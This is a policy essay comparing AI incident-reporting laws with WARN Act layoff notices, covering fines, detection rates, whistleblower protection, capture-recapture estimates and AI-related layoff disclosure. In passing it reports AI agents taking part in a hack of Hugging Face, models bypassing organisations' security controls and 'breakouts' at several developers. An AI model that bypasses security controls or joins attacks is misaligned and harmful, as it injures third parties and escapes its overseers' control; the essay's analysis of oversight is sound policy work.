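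New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, so affected people can't sue over a breach of the law. California's SB 53 lets only the attorney general recover its penalties, but it doesn't affect other legal rights. Someone injured by a model there can still sue for the injury under ordinary law, but not for the developer's failure to report it. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, also concerns the injury rather than the failure to report it.

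Employees have more power. An employee who manages incident risks can sue a California developer that punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

An attorney general can demand records before filing a case and doesn't need a client who knows about the incident. But if only the attorney general can enforce a law, it goes unenforced when the office lacks the staff or the will to act. Under layoff law, thousands of people can sue, but most of them lack the facts. An AI law could let the attorney general act first and allow others to sue if the office does nothing within, say, six months.

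The American fines also lack two useful features of WARN back pay. Back pay grows with the number of people affected, whereas SB 53 has the same $1 million maximum for an unreported incident that kills 51 people as for one that kills 5,000. Back pay also grows with each day of the violation. Under SB 53, sending a report three days late and never sending it each count as one violation, though a court can treat the second as more severe. A developer that has missed the deadline therefore has less reason to send the report than it would if the fine grew daily.

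Illinois uses a daily penalty elsewhere in its law. A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it operates a frontier model in the state, and a state agency can fine the developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The legislature could have set a larger daily fine for missing incident reports.

### When silence is cheaper

A company that considers only its own finances will hide an incident if it expects disclosure to cost more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If disclosure would cost $300,000, a $1 million fine is enough to make hiding the incident the more expensive choice when the chance is 50 percent, because the expected fine is $500,000, but not when the chance is 10 percent and the expected fine is $100,000.

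The table shows the expected penalty at several detection rates, assuming that every company caught pays the maximum. It uses the layoff from the earlier example, with 200 workers who each earn $200 a day.

| Chance of detection and penalty | Layoff, 60 days' pay | Layoff, 42 days' pay | US state AI fine of $1 million | EU fine of €15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $240,000 | $168,000 | $100,000 | €1.5 million |
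| 25% | $600,000 | $420,000 | $250,000 | €3.75 million |
| 50% | $1.2 million | $840,000 | $500,000 | €7.5 million |
| 100% | $2.4 million | $1.68 million | $1 million | €15 million |

At any given detection rate, an employer that dismisses 200 people without notice faces a larger expected penalty than a developer that conceals a deadly AI incident and risks a $1 million state fine, even though the developer is probably much bigger. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that fine is 0.2 percent of revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. For one with $10 billion, it is less than an hour of sales. The EU's maximum fine for the larger developer would be $300 million.

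Suppose a developer expects a report to cost it $600,000 in lawyers, engineers' time and lost business. Reporting is cheaper than risking the $1 million fine only if the chance of paying the fine is above 60 percent. For the EU's €15 million fine, that threshold is about 4 percent.

This simple comparison somewhat exaggerates the temptation to stay silent. If a developer hides an incident and it comes out, the fine, legal fees and lost business cost $1.6 million in total. Reporting is therefore cheaper once the chance of detection passes 37.5 percent. A cover-up may also damage the company's reputation more than the incident itself would have.

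But courts rarely have to impose the maximum, and the developer may reasonably doubt that it would lose, because the definitions are unclear. A company that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being caught and, if caught, a 50 percent chance of losing in court faces an expected fine of at most $250,000.

These figures show that a $1 million maximum fine is too low to work by itself unless detection is likely or reporting puts little burden on the developer. They can't show how many developers will stay silent, because no one knows the real detection rate for AI incidents. A legislature could raise the fine to a share of revenue, as the EU has. It could also reduce the burden of reporting, as confidentiality already does in part in California.

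### Reporting without punishment

Some governments argue that penalties make companies less candid. In January 2025, an Indian government subcommittee proposed a national database of AI incidents and advised against using it to penalise those who report. The IT ministry kept the database in the guidelines it published that November. The idea is that engineers will describe a failure sooner and more openly if the description can't be used as evidence against their employer.

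In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. It gives pilots a strong reason to report, but only because the regulator could otherwise punish them for the violation.

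Removing penalties also leaves companies with most of their reasons to avoid disclosure. Employers would fear resignations and sabotage even without fines, and an AI developer would still have to worry about how customers would react and about lawsuits from injured people. The companies with the worst incidents have the most to lose from disclosing them, so a purely voluntary database would probably miss the most important reports.

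The layoff evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. In the WARN Act's first years, workers brought few lawsuits and enforcement seemed unlikely, and employers apparently gave little more notice than they would have without the law.

The Indian approach makes more sense for near misses and minor faults. A regulator wants thousands of these reports, the developer has done little or no harm, and the threat of a fine could encourage it to stop looking for problems. When an incident has killed someone, the case for not punishing a failure to report it is very weak.

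### Punishing the incident and punishing silence

Much of the disagreement about penalties disappears if the law treats an incident and the failure to report it separately. A penalty for failing to report gives companies more reason to report, whereas a penalty for the incident discourages reporting because a company that reports gives the state evidence against itself.

Suppose the law fines a developer $5 million for causing an incident and $1 million for failing to report it, and the chance of detection is 25 percent. A developer that reports the incident pays $5 million, while one that stays silent pays an expected $1.5 million (25 percent of $6 million), so developers have a strong reason to hide incidents. If the law cuts the fine for causing an incident to $1 million for developers that report on time, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent.

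SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to report a critical safety incident, but not for the incident itself. It also penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk. But a large developer also commits a violation if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. An honest incident report may reveal such a failure, and nothing in SB 53 prevents the attorney general from using the report to seek a fine. The legislature could solve this problem by reducing the fine for framework violations that a developer discloses in a prompt and complete report.

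Under the European Commission's template for reporting incidents with general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This reassurance is sensible but weaker than a reduced penalty, because the Commission may still use the facts in the report to find a violation.

A state can lower or waive its own fine in exchange for a developer's incident report, but it should not reduce what the developer owes to the people it injured. A patient harmed because a chatbot recommended the wrong dose has the same medical bills whether or not the developer reported the incident.

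People harmed by a developer's failure to report could also have their own claim. In the earlier example of the faulty medical model, the 20 patients who fell ill after the report was due would have to show that a report would have led someone to correct the model in time, which could be hard. The law could make this easier by presuming that the report would have led to a timely correction unless the developer proved otherwise. The WARN Act similarly makes employers prove their excuses.

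## What happens to the reports and how missing ones are found

Each state's dislocated worker unit receives WARN notices and uses them to plan visits to the workplaces. On these visits, known as rapid response, staff tell workers about job services and training. No federal agency collects the notices, so GAO had to gather them state by state.

Economists can also use the notices to forecast unemployment. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, collected notices from the states and added up the workers they covered. Changes in this total tend to come before changes in new unemployment claims in the same state, and before changes in the unemployment rate and private employment. This makes sense because a worker who gets 60 days' notice in March usually has no reason to claim benefits until May. Krolikowski and Lunsford also re-created past forecasts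 of the unemployment rate, using roughly the data forecasters would have had at the time. The forecasts were more accurate when they included the notices.

### Why incomplete reports can still show a trend

Employers gave notice of only about a third of the events that seemed to require it in 2001, but a forecaster mainly needs to know whether layoffs are rising or falling. Suppose employers lay off 100,000 workers one year and 150,000 the next, and notices cover 36 percent of them each year. The number of workers covered then rises from 36,000 to 54,000, a 50 percent increase, the same as the increase in layoffs. Krolikowski and Lunsford found that the WARN totals move closely with two other measures of layoffs, so the missing share seems stable enough for this purpose.

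But the total doesn't show which employers filed nothing, or whether a rise comes from more layoffs or better compliance. If layoffs stayed at 100,000 and notices covered 54 percent of them instead of 36, the total would rise by the same 50 percent.

Public records of AI incidents may not even show whether incidents are rising or falling. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars with California's mandatory collision reports. If the database caught a steady share of collisions, the two monthly counts would rise and fall together. Their correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late press coverage raised it to 0.20 at most.

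Journalists probably cover the most dramatic collisions, which are not a fixed share of the total. The database also records at most four incidents a month, so a single news story can change the count a lot. Reports under SB 53 would not depend on press attention, but there would probably also be too few of them to show a trend.

### The second list that layoff researchers lost

To find employers that gave no notice, a researcher needs a list of layoffs that doesn't depend on notices. The Mass Layoff Statistics programme provided one. When at least 50 people who had worked for the same employer claimed unemployment benefits within five weeks, state staff contacted the employer to find out whether there had been a layoff and how long it would last.

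The Bureau of Labor Statistics ended the programme in 2013 to protect its core statistics, after automatic federal spending cuts, known as the sequester, forced it to save more than $30 million.

Nobody seems to have repeated GAO's national match. Later researchers have mostly used sources that can't produce a compliance rate. The survey of displaced workers shows how many people received notice, but not how many were entitled to it. Studies that start from the notices, such as Krolikowski and Lunsford's, leave out employers that filed none.

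Government employment records are a possible replacement. Fallick, Foote and colleagues matched notices to these records. Another researcher could instead start with workplaces that suddenly lost 50 jobs and look for their notices. This would be a weaker test than GAO's, because a fall in employment doesn't show whether people were dismissed or resigned. States still process unemployment claims, so the federal government could also rebuild the old programme if it were willing to pay for it. A legislature that wants to know whether companies comply with an AI reporting law should use the same law to fund a second list of incidents to check the reports against, and keep funding it after the first few years.

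### Who else can see an AI incident

No single organisation can see every sign of an AI incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues, because the signs may be spread across developers, cloud providers and the companies that build products on a model. When Hugging Face was hacked, for example, it detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to tests of its own models, KQED reported. Hugging Face did not know at the time who was behind the attack.

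| Possible second list | What it can include | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Harm that journalists cover or the public submits | Failures inside companies, secret settlements |
| Complaints from users | Harm that people notice themselves | The cause, and similar harm to others |
| Cloud and security firms | Intrusions and unusual activity on computer systems | Whether a model was responsible, harm from bad advice |
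| Outside auditors | Events in the records a developer keeps | Events the developer never recorded |
| Embedded evaluators | Tests and internal discussions they have access to | Harm outside the company, work outside their agreed scope |
| Employees | Events in their own team | Events elsewhere, whether the company has filed a report |

Victims and security firms may be the best source on cyberattacks, since they have their own logs and don't need the developer's cooperation, but they may not know an AI model was involved. By the end of September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In some cases the models had bypassed an organisation's security controls. The state could learn a lot from copies of those notices, but they would not be an independent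 check on OpenAI, because OpenAI decided whom to notify. An independent list would have to come from the organisations themselves, which can already report critical safety incidents through Cal OES's portal.

Public incident databases depend partly on when companies choose to disclose incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A database that dated incidents by disclosure would show a cluster that summer, even if the breakouts had happened months apart.

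Outside groups can also check what developers publish. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in its safety framework. Outsiders can argue about this case because they can read the documents, but they can't check an incident that a developer has kept to itself.

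Auditors can look at unpublished records. An auditor could pick 200 entries at random from a developer's internal incident log, decide which ones the law covered, and check whether the developer had reported them. This would be like GAO's match, with the log as the second list. This method would miss events the developer failed to log, so auditors would also need to check how the developer decides what to log. California has recently passed two laws that could help, according to its governor. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

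Embedded evaluators work inside a company for longer than a visiting auditor and see more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

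These evaluators may well learn of incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. But both companies agreed to the arrangements voluntarily, and the company that most needs checking may never invite evaluators in. And if a company could have the details of an unreported incident redacted as confidential, the incident might be missing from the evaluators' published work as well as from the state's files.

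Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One confirmed having been the company's contact with METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, for reviews of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. Even if that is true, its other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less.

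### Limits on whistleblower protection in California

SB 53 gives employees two kinds of protection, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. It protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. It protects employees who report a danger that doesn't break any law only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether that means a small safety team or everyone who works on information security.

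The protection for reporting violations is the more useful one for finding missing reports, but the employee needs reasonable cause to believe both that the incident was reportable and that the company did not report it. Incident reports are confidential, so the employee may have no way to check whether the company filed one. LawAI points out that this gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they file a report.

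It can be just as hard to judge whether an incident was reportable. In a separate commentary, LawAI calls it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face hack triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. An engineer can't be expected to settle a question that specialist lawyers find unclear. The law protects an employee who is wrong but had reasonable cause, though the employee may have to lose their job and go to court before learning whether a judge thinks the cause was reasonable.

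The protection for reporting dangers covers only those that result from a catastrophic risk, which is a very high threshold. LawAI notes that an employee who expected 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

Contractors and outside evaluation companies have no protection under SB 53. This is a serious gap because frontier developers often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. The law also protects covered employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It therefore doesn't protect an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about an unreported incident.

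The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum penalty for other violations. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee could be a stronger deterrent, since the employee could win damages and a court order. But Tech Policy Press describes the remedies as ambiguous and criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, so the employee may first have to argue about which remedies are available. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed the protections late in the process.

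Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board every quarter. The channel could get problems fixed sooner, but the state will not hear about them unless someone also reports them to the authorities.

### Estimating how many incidents are on neither list

Two incomplete lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second group. If 40 percent of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40 percent of all the fish.

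Suppose developers report 40 incidents to a state in a year, and a separate list from victims and security firms contains 30 that meet the same legal definition. Twelve incidents are on both lists. Developers therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents on the second list, or 40 percent. If they also reported 40 percent of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of about 100:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

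The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 130 for the total.

The calculation assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to appear on the second. This is often false, because some incidents are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose the true total is 100 incidents, of which 50 are conspicuous, such as attacks on other companies, and 50 are obscure.

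| | Conspicuous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reported by developers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| On the second list | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| On both lists | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 75 |

The lists are the same size as before, but they now share 16 incidents instead of 12, so the estimated total falls to 75. Developers also appear to have reported 53 percent of incidents (16 of 30), although the true rate is still 40 percent. This happens even though nobody has copied from anyone else or tried to mislead the state.

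Estimating conspicuous and obscure incidents separately would give the right total here, but the estimate for obscure incidents depends on a single shared case. If chance had produced two shared cases, that estimate would have been 25, and with none there would be no estimate.

The error would be larger if developers mainly reported incidents that were already public. If the lists shared 20 incidents, the estimated total would be 60 and the apparent compliance rate would be 67 percent. A regulator can reduce this problem by excluding from the match any incident that was public before the developer reported it.

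Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If developers mostly reported failures in their own tests, while victims reported attacks on their systems, the lists might share only six incidents, and the estimate would be 200, twice the true number. A regulator therefore needs to know how each list was compiled before trusting the estimate. When the lists tend to include the same incidents, as seems more likely for AI, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

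### What governments will publish

From January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The agency must anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblower disclosures. The original incident reports stay confidential. According to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley, covered employees' reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are also exempt from California's public records law.

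In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports once the state's law takes effect. The EU AI Act sets no date for publishing incident reports. National authorities must notify the European Commission of serious incidents, and the authorities that receive this information must protect any trade secrets in it.

No incident report filed under SB 53 in 2026, and no count of such reports, appears to have become public, so outsiders can't tell how many reports developers filed, if any. The public learned what it knows about the Hugging Face hack, including that about 700 AI agents took part, from OpenAI and outside investigators, according to Mission Local. More details may come out in court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over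 its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

Anonymised totals will also prevent outsiders from looking for missing reports. A WARN notice names the employer and the date, so anyone with a list of layoffs can check it against the notices. If Cal OES announces that developers reported four incidents, nobody outside the agency can tell which incidents those were. The state may have good reason to withhold details, because there are so few developers that a description without a name could still identify one. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

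Cal OES could do the matching itself, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did for GAO. It could compare developers' reports with public databases and reports from victims, and publish only the size of each list and the number of incidents they share. Outsiders could then make the capture-recapture estimate without learning which company had reported what. With only a few incidents a year, Cal OES would probably have to combine several years before the estimate was useful.

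## Reporting AI as the cause of job losses

Federal law doesn't require an employer to say in a WARN notice whether it is replacing people with software. The employer must give a reason only if it provides less notice than the law requires. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. In about the first year, more than 160 companies filed, and none answered yes, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

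In public announcements, by contrast, employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts they announced. The figure was 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Giella reports these numbers in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), citing Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs.

### New York's checkbox

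Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025. At the time, knowledge of AI replacing workers came largely from anecdotes and speculation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*. Besides the question, Hochul's original proposal would also have required employers to give workers access to training and support if AI was the reason for a mass layoff, according to SHRM's *Proposed AI Disclosure Under New York’s WARN Act*.

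New York's Department of Labor added the question as a checkbox on its notice form. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. The form covers more layoffs than a federal one would because the state requires notice for some layoffs of as few as 25 people, as Gutstein and Uddin explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

The companies that filed gave other reasons, such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a relocation. Nobody appears to have published a count for the second year, and the first-year result was still the latest when Giella wrote about the form in December 2026.

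If technology had contributed to the layoffs at 2 percent of companies, and every company answered honestly, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that all 160 would answer no. So if the answers were honest, the true share was probably below 2 percent. That is hard to believe, because the question isn't limited to AI and doesn't require technology to be the main cause. A shop that cut cashiers partly because it had installed self-checkout machines, for example, should have ticked the box.

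### Why the two figures don't contradict each other

Challenger counts jobs nationwide, while the New York result counts companies in one state. A single company that announced 20,000 cuts because of AI would account for about a seventh of Challenger's 2026 total. In New York it would count once, or not at all if it had no large layoff there. The periods also differ, since most of New York's first year fell in 2025, when employers blamed AI for far fewer cuts.

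A public announcement often describes a plan, whereas a WARN notice concerns particular people at a particular workplace. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the insurers and consumer goods makers citing AI in November connected it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". Such a company might tell investors that AI will let it employ 1,000 fewer people within three years. It could make some of that reduction by not replacing people who leave, which requires no notice. It could also truthfully tell New York that the 60 people it dismissed in June worked on a contract that had ended.

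Companies that blame AI for layoffs can mean different things. Software may already do the work of the people who are leaving, managers may expect it to do that work next year, or the company may be cutting staff to pay for its AI projects. Only in the first case has automation clearly contributed to the layoff. In the other two, managers could cite AI in public and leave the automation box on New York's layoff notice form blank without believing they had lied.

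### Possible reasons for the zero

AI may have caused few of these layoffs. Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss" (*The Impact of AI on the Workforce*). If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer people, most of its effect won't appear in layoff notices. This could explain a low number in New York, but it doesn't easily explain zero, because the question covers every kind of automation.

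The question is also vague. Employers have no definition of "technological innovation or automation", so they may not know whether a minor contribution counts. They may also wonder whether they have to answer, because, as National Law Review points out, New York never changed its WARN statute to match the form. Lawyers seem unsure about this too, since Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

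But confused employers should make mistakes in both directions, so a few of the 160 would probably have ticked the box to be safe, much as many employers send WARN notices that the law doesn't require. Vagueness probably matters mostly because it gives employers that would rather say no a respectable argument for doing so.

Most employers would rather answer no. Answering yes puts the company's name on a public list of businesses that replaced people with machines, and it leads to a follow-up question. An employer that remembered Hochul's original proposal might also have feared that a yes would oblige it to pay for training. Answering no has none of these drawbacks. The question isn't in the statute, so a wrong answer probably carries no penalty, and there is no sign that the state has checked any answers.

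This is the most convincing explanation for a result of exactly zero, but it also means we can learn almost nothing about AI's role in the layoffs from that result. Employers with these incentives would leave the box empty whether automation had contributed to none of the layoffs or half of them.

The public figures may be wrong in the other direction, overstating the job losses AI causes. Bloomberg Government describes executives and investors as generally optimistic that AI will improve profits and productivity. A chief executive announcing 2,000 job cuts may therefore find it easier to talk about AI than about falling sales. If many do, Challenger's total is too high, and some of the "no" answers in New York are more accurate than the press releases.

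These explanations can all be partly true, but each predicts something that a researcher could look for.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI caused few of the layoffs | Company records show that the work ended, or that other people took it over |
| The question is too vague | Yes answers appear after the state defines its terms and changes nothing else |
| An honest yes is costly | Employers report automation in a confidential survey but not on the public form |
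| Nobody checks a false no | Yes answers rise after the state starts checking |
| Companies cite AI to please investors | Companies that blamed AI soon hire people for the same jobs |

The easiest test would be to list the companies that publicly blamed AI for layoffs in New York and look up what they told the state. If a company's two accounts differed, the test wouldn't show which was true.

The state would have to look at internal records to find out whether companies that answered "no" were telling the truth, but it wouldn't need to check many. If 10 percent of those answers were false, a random check of 20 of these companies would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one, provided the records were good enough to expose it.

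### What the newer laws and bills ask for

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut law has required an employer that sends the state a federal WARN notice to disclose whether the job losses "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", according to Ogletree Deakins. The law makes clear that employers have to answer, but "related to" is no clearer than New York's "contributed". *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026), a summary for human resources staff, describes the question as whether the layoffs are "the result of" AI, which is a stricter test. Two employers with the same facts could give different answers depending on which text they had read.

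The act also seems to do little to punish a wrong answer. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets the attorney general enforce its rules on hiring software, but not the layoff question. Connecticut is still a useful comparison with New York. If employers that file in both states answer yes in Connecticut and no in New York, the legal duty to answer probably affects their answers.

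California's SB 951 requires much more detail. Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it left the state's layoff thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It takes effect in July 2027. It applies when an employer already owes notice and AI or other automation has caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the employer must then state:

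- how many of the job losses are substantially due to automation, in which occupations and where
- which of the workers' job functions it will automate
- what type of AI system or other technology it is using

The employer must also identify the notice as a "technology displacement" in a line at the top. The state will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

Earlier drafts would have covered many more events. One required 90 days' notice when automation displaced 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever was less. Several also required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law only requires the Employment Development Department to study AI's effects on hiring and report by January 2028. But legislators did improve the definition of cause. The June version of the bill counted only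 job losses "caused in whole" by automation, according to a California Legislature analysis. Almost any employer could have avoided that requirement by pointing to one other reason for the layoff.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require every business in the state that has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded to report by March 1 each year, whether or not it has laid anyone off. Each business would estimate how many people it had displaced and how many people's hours it had cut "due in full or in part" to AI, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026). It would also estimate how many people it had hired because of AI and how many vacant jobs it had decided not to fill, and describe how it uses AI. The text doesn't specify whether a national company should count only its workers in New York, though the Department of Labor could settle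 this when it designs the form.

The Senate passed the bill 38 to 22 and the Assembly passed it 105 to 35, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In early September, lawmakers were still urging Governor Hochul to act on it (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026), and no signature or veto has been reported since. If she signs it, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

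State Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, asked how anyone would know that AI had affected a job. If he used ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring somebody, that would not count under the bill's wording, because nobody had held the job before. This strengthens his objection, since a company that grows without hiring would have nothing to report under either heading.

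A large advantage of a yearly report over a question on a layoff form is that every covered business has to file, even if its answer is zero, so the department can compare the reports with a list of businesses and see which are missing. But the penalty is weak. A business that doesn't file risks up to $500 a day, but if it corrects the problem within 90 days of the state's notice, the state must reduce or waive the penalty, so the business could wait to file until the state notices. A business that files on time but enters an implausible zero may face no penalty, because the bill penalises a failure to report.

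The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require quarterly reports from public companies, federal agencies and some private companies chosen by the Labor Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The research organisation GovAI lists it as one of six bills on AI and the labour market in *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), companies would report layoffs, hires, unfilled jobs and retraining "substantially due" to AI within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the data 30 days later. The bill would not require employers to warn anyone before a layoff, and it contains no penalty. It requires companies to disclose "any" such impact, so a company that found none might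 argue that it didn't need to file.

| | What triggers the report | Required link to AI | Deadline | Penalty for a wrong answer | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York checkbox, since March 2025 | A layoff that needs state notice | Technology "contributed" | With the 90-day notice | Doubtful | Individual notices |
| Connecticut law, since October 2026 | A layoff that needs federal notice | "Related to" AI or other technology | With the 60-day notice | No clear one | Not settled |
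| California SB 951, from July 2027 | A layoff that needs state notice | "In whole or in substantial part" | With the 60-day notice | No separate one | Summaries and quarterly totals |
| New York AI Labor Information Act (not in force) | A new year | "In full or in part" | March 1 | Up to $500 a day for not reporting | A yearly report with combined data |
| Federal Clarity Act (bill) | A new quarter | "Substantially due" | 30 days after the quarter | None | Quarterly reports and data |

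### One layoff, several answers

Because the definitions differ, totals from these laws won't be comparable. Suppose a company dismisses 500 people. It dismisses 300 because it has lost orders, 120 because software now does nearly all of their work, and 80 partly because of the lost orders and partly because software lets the remaining staff do more.

| Rule | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| New York checkbox | Yes |
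| Connecticut law | Yes |
| California SB 951 | 120, or nothing if 120 of 500 is not a "substantial part" |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | 200 |
| Federal Clarity Act | 120, perhaps more |

Adding up the 200s would exaggerate AI's effect, since a job counts in full even if AI played a small part in its loss, while adding up California's answers would probably understate it. At a Senate hearing on a different bill, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for common definitions of AI adoption so that policymakers could "compare apples to apples", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*. Common definitions would help, but employers would still decide what counts as substantial.

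### Asking for facts instead of a conclusion

New York's checkbox asks for a conclusion. In plainer words, the question is:

> Did AI or other automation contribute to these job losses? Yes or no.

To answer, the employer has to judge what would have happened without the technology. Honest managers at the same company could disagree, and it would be very hard to prove that either had lied. A better question would ask for facts that the employer already has:

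> List the main tasks of each type of job you are cutting. For each task, state whether other employees, a contractor, software, or nobody will do it after the layoff. If software will do it, name the product and give the date you first used it for that task.

An employer can say who or what will do the dismissed workers' tasks without blaming AI for the layoffs, and others can check the answer. The workers know what their tasks were and may have spent their last months correcting the software's mistakes. The company will have dated contracts and invoices. If it wrote that nobody would do a task that its software had been doing since March, the state would have a false statement of fact to investigate rather than a difference of opinion.

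The state could then apply one definition to every employer. For example, it might count a job as automated if software took over at least half of its tasks in the year before the layoff. If that definition worked poorly, statisticians could choose another and recalculate the old figures, which they couldn't do if employers had only answered yes or no.

Under SB 951, an employer must report some of these facts, including the job functions it will automate, but only if it first concludes that automation was a substantial cause. An employer that decides otherwise sends an ordinary notice, and the state never sees the facts behind that decision. New York's form has the same flaw, since an employer names the technology only after ticking the box. California could fix this by asking every employer that files a layoff notice the factual questions. Answering them would add some work, but an employer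 about to dismiss 50 people should already know who will do their jobs.

Facts about which tasks software has taken over don't prove that it caused job losses. A call centre might introduce a chatbot in January, lose 40 percent of its customers in June and dismiss half its staff in July. Its form would show that software had taken over many calls, but the company might have dismissed the same people anyway. To estimate the chatbot's effect, an economist would have to compare the company with similar ones that had lost customers but had no chatbot, and the forms would at least show which companies to compare.

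Employers can also answer factual questions vaguely. California requires only the type of system, so a company could write "productivity software". Asking for a product name and a date helps, but less so for a general AI assistant that everyone in an office uses, because the employer could truthfully name it in almost any layoff. The question therefore has to be about particular tasks.

Employers will be less candid on any form if an honest answer costs them money. A second New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require employers to describe the tasks they are automating and name the vendor, according to National Law Review. That information would be useful, but the bill would also give workers displaced by automation 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining, so an employer could save three months' wages by describing the layoff as a response to weak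 sales. The penalties, which reach $10,000 a day for wilful violations, might deter some false answers if the state could detect them. It would be simpler to offer the same help to everyone who loses a job in a large layoff. Workers need the help whatever the cause, and employers would then gain nothing by hiding the automation.

A developer that has to decide in an AI incident report whether its model "materially contributed" to a death is in much the same position as an employer facing New York's checkbox, except that answering yes could have far worse consequences. The developer could instead be required to state in its first report which version of the model was running, what commands it issued and when, which outside systems it reached, and which safeguards were switched on. It can usually get these facts from its logs within days, long before its engineers agree on a cause. The regulator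 could then judge the model's contribution itself.

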